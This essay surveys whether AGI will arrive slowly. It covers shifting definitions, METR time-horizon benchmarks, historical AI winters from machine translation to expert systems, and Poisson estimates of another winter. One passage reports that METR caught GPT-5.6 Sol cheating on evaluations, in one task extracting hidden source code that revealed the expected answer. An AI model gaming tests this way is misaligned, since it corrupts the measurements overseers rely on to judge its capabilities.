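# Slow Paths to AGI: Repeated AI Winters and a Future of Narrow Systems

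## What slow progress toward AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all cognitive work as well as a competent human. Researchers have been trying to build such a system since the 1950s, and they still disagree about when, or whether, it will exist. Funding for AI research and interest in it have risen and fallen several times since then. An AI winter is a period of years in which both fall sharply after disappointed expectations. By December 2026, AI capabilities had been rising fast for about two years, but the share prices of AI companies had just fallen steeply.

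*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Progress would be slow by the developers' own targets if AGI arrived well after the mid-2030s, and the slowest case is that it never arrives.

A narrow system does a limited set of tasks well and cannot learn new kinds of task on its own. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a clear example because using it more will not teach it to draft a contract. The large language models behind today's chatbots don't fit well into either category, narrow systems or AGI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, a much less demanding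 standard than AGI.

### How the definition moves the date

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* uses a looser definition, AI that can learn and reason like humans. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to that model.

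He has some evidence if the standard is the ability to learn unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract environments that a system has to work out without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% on it with a software layer that uses OpenAI's own features, and 62.7% with the neutral layer that allows comparison between developers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, does not consider even a perfect score proof of AGI, because closed, deterministic puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

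The answer is different for economic work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. By the charter's definition, AGI was still some way off in November 2026. Genewein and colleagues also treat AGI as still to come, perhaps within a decade or perhaps later.

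So one generation of models supports an arrival date of 2026 or of the 2030s, depending largely on whether the definition requires AGI to do "most" valuable work or "nearly all" cognitive work. Under the first definition, AGI arrives when machines master the typical task, but under the second it arrives only when they master the hardest ones too. A single field that takes twenty more years to automate would then delay AGI by twenty years.

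### The AI effect

People also tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This tendency is called the AI effect. Chess was such a sign until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov and critics attributed the win to brute force. Speech recognition and reading printed text were also once core problems of AI, but are now considered ordinary engineering. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called the AI effect an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think*, because it leaves AI researchers with only the problems they have not yet solved.

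An observer who looks only at unsolved problems will always see failures and may conclude that there has been no progress. Changes in how people use the label "artificial intelligence" also distort statistics. During past AI winters, some researchers avoided the term because it had a bad reputation, so counting only projects with that label would exaggerate the decline. Companies now use the label freely in marketing, which creates the opposite bias.

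Some of these revisions are fair, though. Deep Blue's methods turned out to be of little use outside chess, and people who had thought that chess required general intelligence were wrong about chess. Critics are much more credible if they name the decisive test before a machine passes it than if they call the test inadequate afterwards.

### Four things that can slow

Discussions of an AI slowdown often conflate funding, capability (what the best systems can do), adoption (how widely people and firms use them) and public interest. Each can slow without the others slowing.

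In late November 2026, the market fell while AI models kept improving. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that the market had dropped so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The same newsletter covered new models from OpenAI and Google, and a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, by Anthropic's model Claude and a human collaborator. This is one blogger's account, and share prices are only an early and unreliable sign of what will happen to research budgets.

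Progress can also disappoint during an investment boom. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, this exponential growth produces only linear gains in capability.

Slow adoption of AI across an economy is weak evidence about its capability. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week in early 2026. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Differences in what the best models can do hardly explain that gap. Public interest is also weak evidence about capability. By 2000, industry was widely using techniques from AI research even though the name "AI" had little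 appeal.

Slow progress is different from a deliberate pause, in which developers could go further but choose not to, as when OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Developers can end a pause by deciding to resume, but that decision is not enough when progress has stalled for lack of money, chips or ideas.

"Slow takeoff", which is easily confused with slow progress, means that AI improves gradually after AGI, from human-level systems to far stronger ones. Genewein and colleagues informally describe superintelligence, the far end of that process, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. If AGI arrived in 2029 and superintelligence in 2060, progress would be fast and takeoff slow. Slow progress could also be followed by a fast takeoff, with AGI in 2070 and superintelligence a year later, because AGI systems might do AI research themselves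 and so speed up their own improvement.

### Three slow futures

A plateau is a period in which the best systems stop gaining capability, whatever happens to funding. It need not bring a winter. If models stayed at their late-2026 level, better hardware and more efficient algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload, by at least fourfold a year according to an estimate by Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Businesses could spend a decade finding uses for AI as it became cheaper, even if its capabilities did not improve.

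On a stop-and-go path, periods of fast progress alternate with AI winters, and AGI arrives only after many such cycles. The field's history has followed this pattern so far, with a long slump between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s and a boom after 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) began to win most benchmarks. Progress could continue this way without ever reaching a permanent ceiling if investors and governments lost patience more than once.

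The remaining possibility is that AI systems stay narrow without a plateau or a winter. Companies might keep building systems like AlphaFold for one field after another, with steady funding and gains in each, because customers want reliable tools for particular jobs and nobody finds it worthwhile to build a general one.

The three can also occur in sequence, with general models stalling, investors withdrawing, and only the firms with specialised products surviving. But a plateau at the level of 2026 would not by itself produce a world of narrow systems, since people could still use the broad models that already exist.

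### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how fast AI capability is rising comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Fox describes the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches a stated level, 50% by default. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that the model works for 12 hours.

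METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the decline. The choice of success rate matters a great deal. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a 50% horizon of sixteen hours, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about four hours at 80%. Those two values imply that b is close to 1. On the same curve the 99% horizon would be h/99, or roughly ten minutes. That last figure is an extrapolation, and Marcus rightly objects that there are no data at such levels of reliability, which are the levels many jobs require.

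The 50% horizon has still risen steeply. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last estimate is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could help establish its upper limit.

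Later measurements had more problems. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Some estimates for the best available models are 30 to 40 hours. Naam reproduces one by Benjamin Todd, but Todd inferred it from Anthropic's internal capability index and did not test models on tasks of that length.

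The benchmark's software tasks also differ from real work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats several differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every answer, no other agents are involved, and resources are seldom tight. Naam compares the benchmark with success rates on real tasks inside two AI companies. At 80% success, he finds horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from the METR trend are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

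Part of that gap arises because METR counts the working time of generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this would leave a three- or fourfold discrepancy. Naam's more troubling claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long a model can do real work unsupervised, but the company's own figures do not look like a plateau.

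### Where the best systems stood in late 2026

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 overall and a record 170 in mathematics on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Genewein and colleagues expect feats such as these to become cheap: a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Many of these claims come from the developers.

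The same models still failed most long professional assignments. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested them on work in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best score was 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report on the test, each task had an eight-hour limit, every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered some results in biology and cybersecurity, so the test understates what a few models could do, but those filters do not explain the zeros in law. Performance varied even within a single job, with OpenAI's agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

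Progress had not visibly slowed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or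 data over the following twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the visit, and it had little confidence in that forecast.

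## What an AI winter is and which past episodes qualify

The phrase "AI winter" became known through a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The field was booming, and companies, the armed forces and venture capitalists were competing for a small supply of trained researchers. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened the panel by describing a worst case for the next five years, which he thought unlikely. In it, the US military's new AI programme would collapse, the Japanese government would abandon its own, every start-up would fail, the big companies would lose interest, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

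The panel's transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), does not contain the chain reaction that a popular account attributes to the panellists. In that account, researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. The speakers disputed some of these steps. Roger Schank, also at Yale, dismissed the press as "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried about big business. He said companies were staffing their AI groups with people who had often done little more than read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts at all. He expected customers whose systems were helpful, but less so than they had hoped,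 to learn the technology's limits and keep paying.

The first link has more support, since Drew McDermott said that experienced researchers were already uneasy. In two earlier episodes, though, the pessimism that mattered came from people the funders had asked for advice.

### Four tests

An episode counts as an AI winter only if both funding and interest fall. Money from the field's main backers must drop by at least a third and stay down for three years or more, and fewer people must join the field, attend its conferences or write about it over the same period. The exact cut-off is arbitrary, and most verdicts rest on partial evidence because complete budget figures are rare.

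Research output and capability need their own tests. Output falls when researchers publish less and start fewer projects, and capability stalls when systems stop improving. These measures don't determine whether there was a winter, but they strongly affect how far it set back AGI.

Whether a downturn counts as an AI winter also depends on its cause and scope. A legislature that restricts all military science isn't necessarily disappointed with AI, and one country or subfield can have a winter while the rest of AI grows.

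*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists further symptoms: companies shut down pilot projects, articles appear about why the technology failed, and grant proposals avoid the term "AI". Avoiding the term is a poor test, because it also happened at the height of the boom. During the 1984 discussion, a man from a large company told the panel that his four-person group was already trying to drop "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems".

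### Machine translation after 1966

In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers announced a bilingual machine. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA hoped for automatic translation of Soviet documents, and the government spent about $20 million on the effort over roughly a decade.

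The three agencies then asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. Its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Labs, took machine translation to mean producing useful text without a human translator or editor. In the National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, the committee found that no program had done this for general scientific text and that none was about to.

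Ambiguity was the main technical obstacle. The historian Thomas Haigh illustrates it in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, with two sentences credited to committee member Anthony Oettinger, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To see that "flies" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, a reader has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not, and the early programs had no such knowledge.

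The committee also questioned how much translation the government needed. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reports that about 500 translators were seeking work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. So even a working translation machine would have been worth less than its backers assumed.

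ALPAC recommended less money for short-term translation projects, but it did not want research on language and computers to stop. The Academy's science policy committee feared that readers would think it did, so the committee's chairman, Harvey Brooks, attached a letter with Pierce's estimate that four or five centres should get a total of $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. That is at least as much as the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year, so ALPAC was formally proposing to redirect the money.

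In practice, most of the funding for translation ended. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, named the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions that still had projects. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says that substantial US funding stopped for some twenty years and that an interest in the subject became almost shameful. In *Machine Translation*, a later survey of the field's history, he gives a gap of about a decade for most research funding, with a revival in the 1980s. Either figure easily meets the funding test, and the embarrassment he describes meets the test for interest.

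This was a winter in one subfield. Historians usually describe the mid-1960s as a golden age for AI as a whole, as Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. Machine translation advanced again in the late 1980s, when an IBM group stopped writing grammatical rules and trained statistical models on large collections of text.

### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. He approved of work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but opposed the attempt to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He judged that this attempt had failed to reach its "grandiose objectives".

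His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. A program with ten options at each step has 100 two-step plans to consider and ten billion ten-step plans. Methods that worked on toy problems would therefore take far too long on real ones.

SHRDLU, the most admired program of the time, is a good example of a program built for a toy problem. Terry Winograd of MIT wrote it to converse in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table, and it correctly answered some convoluted questions. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never robust even in its tiny world, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

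John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, replied to Lighthill that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, but this did not prove that they could overcome it. Computer scientists soon found that many central problems in planning, learning and reasoning were NP-complete or worse, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time on the hardest cases. Lighthill was right about the difficulty, but his conclusion does not quite follow, because a method that fails on the hardest cases can still be useful on ordinary ones.

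Lighthill's report was also less of an independent cause than it looks. According to Haigh, the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre, after someone had lost patience with Michie.

The usual account is that the Lighthill report led to the dismantling of British AI research outside Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, and that large-scale work resumed only in 1983, when the government's Alvey programme brought in £350 million. That would be a national winter of about ten years. There is reasonable evidence that funding fell, though few annual totals, and much less evidence on how many people left the field. Research continued at Edinburgh, where Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, trained in AI during the 1970s.

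### The American cuts of the 1970s

In 1960 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The US defence research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), had the money to back such ambitions, and in the 1960s it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any requirement for specific results.

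Congress then barred the agency from paying for research without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while other accounts date it to 1969. The Vietnam War had made legislators worry that the military had too much influence over universities. This concern had nothing to do with whether AI worked, so the restriction doesn't meet the condition that a winter follows disappointed expectations.

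Speech research is a clearer case of disappointment. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme to build machines that could understand spoken sentences, hoping for a system that would obey a pilot's commands. Carnegie Mellon's program could recognise English only if the speaker used the words in a particular order. By the usual account, DARPA felt cheated and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Yet Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems when the programme ended in 1976, and one of them, Harpy, came close to the original goals. Its designers had built in a great deal of information about what the speaker might say, so the method was hard to apply to other tasks.

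Witnesses disagree about how deep the wider cuts went. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, recalled that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the 1984 panel, said that the agency had sacrificed the speech programme for newer projects but kept most of its AI work intact. Both accounts are imperfect evidence, because Ohlander was repeating what colleagues had told him and Moravec belonged to the community that lost the money.

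### Haigh's case against a first winter

Many histories combine the British and American cuts into a "first AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980. Senator's paper follows this chronology, but Haigh thinks the first winter never happened.

His best evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, by which time one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The field's 1977 international conference drew nearly 1,000 people, and mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of digitised books rose steadily through the decade.

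The 1984 transcript contains more evidence for his view. Ohlander ranked four possible futures, from continued growth to McDermott's winter. The third was a retrenchment that might return the field to where it had been four or five years earlier, in 1979 or 1980. So a DARPA official who knew the field well considered conditions at the end of the "first winter" clearly milder than a winter.

Defenders of the usual account can reply that SIGART's membership measures interest in AI, not funding. If ARPA was outspending the rest of the world, cuts at a few laboratories could have removed a large part of the field's funding while affecting a small minority of its people. Haigh accepts that the most visible laboratories may have suffered, and he suggests that their members' memories shaped the story because those members wrote memoirs and gave keynote speeches.

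The growth figures are also less impressive next to the expansion of computing education. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year. SIGART grew about 21% a year from 1969 to 1978. AI was growing about as fast as computer science as a whole, so comparing it with the slower-growing ACM makes its growth look more exceptional than it was.

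Even so, AI kept pace with a boom in computer science, so interest in the field did not collapse. "Winter" fairly describes Britain after 1973 and perhaps a few American laboratories, but not AI as a whole in the 1970s.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Haigh has no such doubts about the late 1980s. The boom that ended in those years was based on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules to a narrow problem. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules, ran them on test cases and asked the specialist to correct the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading advocate of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the judgement of a highly skilled professional.

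The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to work out which components each customer's order required. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, although another widely quoted figure is $40 million over six years. Senator notes that investment in expert systems had reached around $1 billion a year by 1985. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and others sold expensive workstations with processors built to run Lisp, the programming language used in most American AI research.

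The business of selling specialized Lisp machines failed first. General-purpose machines from Sun and Apollo had far more customers, and by 1987 some of them ran Lisp about as well for much less money. The Lisp machine industry, worth around half a billion dollars, disappeared in roughly a year.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives the same explanation, that expert systems lost out to cheaper desktop computers because they needed special hardware. This can't be the full explanation, because software for expert systems soon ran on desktop computers too, and cheaper hardware should have helped to sell it.

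Haigh's explanation is more convincing. Companies had bought the systems to save on experts, then found they needed new experts to maintain them. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its rules and related infrastructure, and few other companies could afford that. The programs could not learn, and they made absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules. Many also automated a part of the job that took little time. As Senator observes, diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's work, so a program that diagnosed well did not save the doctor much time.

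Relational databases, like expert systems, began as a bold idea that many people doubted, and start-ups with close links to universities brought both to market in about the same years. But relational databases became standard equipment in large companies, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful businesses. So the failure of expert systems was probably not just the result of a bad market for software.

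At the 1984 panel, John McDermott argued that customers would adjust their expectations and stay. His argument failed because many of them had bought systems whose continuing costs exceeded their benefits, and a better understanding of the systems' limits gave these customers a reason to leave.

The winter that followed meets both of the main tests. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups, and university researchers found grants harder to get. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010 mentions of AI in books had fallen to less than a third of their peak. Senator dates the end of this winter to the mid-1990s, whereas Haigh says it lasted two decades. Conference attendance supports Haigh's dates, although it leaves out many people who did related work under labels such as "machine learning"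 and met elsewhere.

Research output held up better. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that many established professors left for other areas. In South Korea, funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The best systems kept improving during these years, which also produced some of the most important work in the field's history. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how backpropagation, a method for adjusting the connections in a neural network, could train networks with several layers. Judea Pearl's 1988 book set out a way for programs to reason with probabilities, where earlier ones had used strict logic. By 1996 bank machines were reading handwritten cheques with neural networks from Bell Labs, and by the end of the decade an ordinary personal computer could transcribe continuous speech.

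### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Two government programmes rose and fell along with expert systems. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build machines that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. The project had not met these goals by 1991, and it ended in June 1992. The ministry funded the work for a decade, although McDermott had imagined it might pull out early. A failed project isn't a winter in itself, and the end of this one is weak evidence about whether other Japanese funding or interest collapsed.

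The project had its greatest effect abroad. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it already had in televisions and motorcycles, and he called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain responded with a research programme called Alvey, and Europe with one called ESPRIT.

In the United States, DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. DARPA promised Congress that the program would have direct military uses, and a self-driving vehicle was one of the test cases. It assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster computers. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

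Speech recognition went well, but most of the other work disappointed. In 1987 Jack Schwarz took over the DARPA office in charge. He considered expert systems merely "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of that year and later turned its computing research toward large numerical calculations. General budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. At the 1984 panel, Ohlander had said there was no chance that DARPA would repeat its retreat from speech research.

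Some of the research survived. Navlab, a DARPA-funded project at Carnegie Mellon, provided a foundation for later self-driving vehicles. The military used a planning tool from the initiative in the first Gulf War, and its admirers say it repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. The cuts are best seen as part of the same winter as the expert-systems crash, because they started within a year of the fall in the Lisp machine market and hit many of the same researchers.

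Haigh slightly overstates the match when he says that McDermott's worst case was taking place "just as described" by the end of the 1980s. Strategic Computing collapsed, most of the Lisp companies failed by the early 1990s, Texas Instruments and Xerox gave up on AI, and researchers renamed their work. But Japan's effort continued until 1992, and some people could always get money for work connected with AI.

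### Who paid, and how long recovery took

The time until large-scale funding returned varied a great deal, and so did the number of people who had to agree to a cut.

| Episode | Who paid | Who withdrew the money | Approximate time until large-scale funding returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Three US agencies | The same agencies, after one committee's report | 10–20 years |
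| British AI, 1973 | Mainly one research council | The council | 10 years |
| Leading US laboratories, about 1974 | Mainly DARPA | DARPA, under a new law | 9 years |
| Expert systems, Lisp machines and Strategic Computing, from 1987 | Companies, investors and DARPA | Many separate customers and investors, and one new DARPA office head | 25 years |

AI funding was easy to cut when it depended on a few funders or one kind of system. Before the 1980s, AI research needed expensive computers and produced little that could be sold, so researchers had to persuade a few public bodies that a great success was near. One sceptical report or impatient official could do a lot of damage. In the 1980s companies were paying as well, but this did not protect the field because so many of them had bought the same kind of system and had the same problems with it.

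A small number of funders can also restore funding quickly. The British and American cuts of the 1970s both ended in 1983, in large part because both governments feared competition from Japan. Expert systems gave them something to invest in. No comparable scare followed after 1987, and large-scale investment returned only after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet easily beat every competitor in a major image-recognition contest.

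Four episodes with such different causes and lengths are a weak basis for estimating how often winters occur, but they share a pattern of failure. In each, a method worked impressively on a small or carefully prepared problem, such as 49 sentences, a table of blocks or a few hundred rules, then became unreliable or too expensive when people tried to extend it.

It is also uncertain how much the longest winter delayed progress. Backpropagation needed far more data and computing power than most researchers had in the 1990s, so some of the 25-year wait would have happened anyway. If funding had continued after 1987, much of it would probably have gone to more expert systems. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, one of the most widely used of its day, had dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones. But the shortage of grants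 reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and nobody can know what they would have discovered.

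## Whether AI winters will recur, and how a market crash differs from one

People who expect another AI winter usually reason from the earlier ones. In their account, AI developers promise more than they can deliver, funders notice and cut the money, and research shrinks because it depends on that money. They argue that today's boom resembles earlier booms and so should end the same way. Their conclusion depends on all of these claims, and some are much stronger than others.

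### The argument for recurrence

History supports the claim that promises exceed results. Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would soon do any job had still not come true by 2026. The European Central Bank sees a similar risk in today's share prices, which depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", according to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026).

But a company can fall short of its biggest promises and still sell something useful. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and that revenue from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. The translation programs of the 1960s had no comparable income. However, the cloud figures overstate what final users pay for AI, because some of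 the cloud companies' customers are AI developers spending their investors' money.

Funders noticed past failures, sometimes through a single committee or adviser. Today thousands of investors study companies' quarterly results and can pull out of weak companies early without abandoning the whole field. David Lebovitz of JPMorgan, quoted in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), thinks investors have begun to "differentiate between players, business models and financing approaches".

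This works only if investors can see how much demand there is. Chipmakers often finance their own customers' purchases and then count the sales as revenue. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned in the review's foreword that such circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. A shortfall in demand could therefore grow unnoticed and then disappoint many investors at once.

The claim that funders will cut their spending is the weakest. The four biggest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have large businesses outside AI, and each risks losing customers to the others if it stops building. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that the company could fund its plans.

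It would also take an enormous cut to return the field to where it was a few years ago. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. With that spending as a rough proxy, a one-third cut lasting three years would meet the funding test for an AI winter. The companies would still be spending about $490 billion a year, nearly twice as much as in 2024.

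Researchers do depend on this money more than they used to. Judea Pearl did not need a data centre for his work on probability, but nobody can train a leading model on a typical university grant. But much of today's capital spending pays for computers that serve customers, so companies could build fewer data centres and still fund their research. Good research is also possible when funding is scarce, since some of the field's best ideas came during its longest winter.

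It is worrying that companies are again betting on one kind of system, as they did in the 1980s, this time similar models that run on similar chips. But Nvidia alone had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than a hundred times the yearly investment in expert systems in 1985. Customers also no longer have to maintain a system's rules themselves, because they get a better model whenever the developer releases one. The analyst Nicholas Mersch adds in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) that customers are using the new data centres, whereas much of what companies built in the dot-com era went unused.

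Even if each of the five claims had a fairly generous 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33% (0.8^5). Someone who expects a winter has to be nearly certain of each claim, and the evidence that funders will make deep cuts lasting years does not justify that certainty.

### A base rate from very few cases

Another approach is to ignore the causes and count how often winters have started. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If k winters began in the 70 years from 1956, when the field got its name, to 2026, the expected number over the next 20 years is

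m = 20k / 70

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), and the chance of two or more is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m).

| Winters counted, 1956–2026 | Expected in the next 20 years | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 25% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 44% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.14 | 68% | 32% |

Haigh, who accepts only the winter of the late 1980s, would use the top row. Most popular histories count two winters. A count of four includes machine translation and treats the British and American cuts of the 1970s as separate winters. Historians' disagreement over the count is therefore enough to move the forecast from 25% to 68%.

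The predictions in the rows also concern different events. Three of the four episodes affected only one subfield, one country or a few laboratories. Counting them therefore supports a 68% chance of another episode like those, which is a much weaker claim than a 68% chance of a winter across the whole field.

Even if everyone agreed that there had been two AI winters in 70 years, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.24 to 7.2 winters per 70 years. The chance of at least one in the next 20 years could then be anywhere from 7% to 87%.

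A constant rate is also unrealistic. A new winter can't begin during an old one, and by Haigh's dates his single winter took up roughly 25 of the 70 years. Counting one winter in the remaining 45 years, instead of in all 70, raises the chance of another within 20 years from 25% to 36%. Winters also follow booms, so the risk is probably higher than average in 2026, unless the new sources of money have lowered it. The base rate is high enough that another winter shouldn't be dismissed, but it gives little reason to expect one.

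### Whether technologies follow a hype cycle

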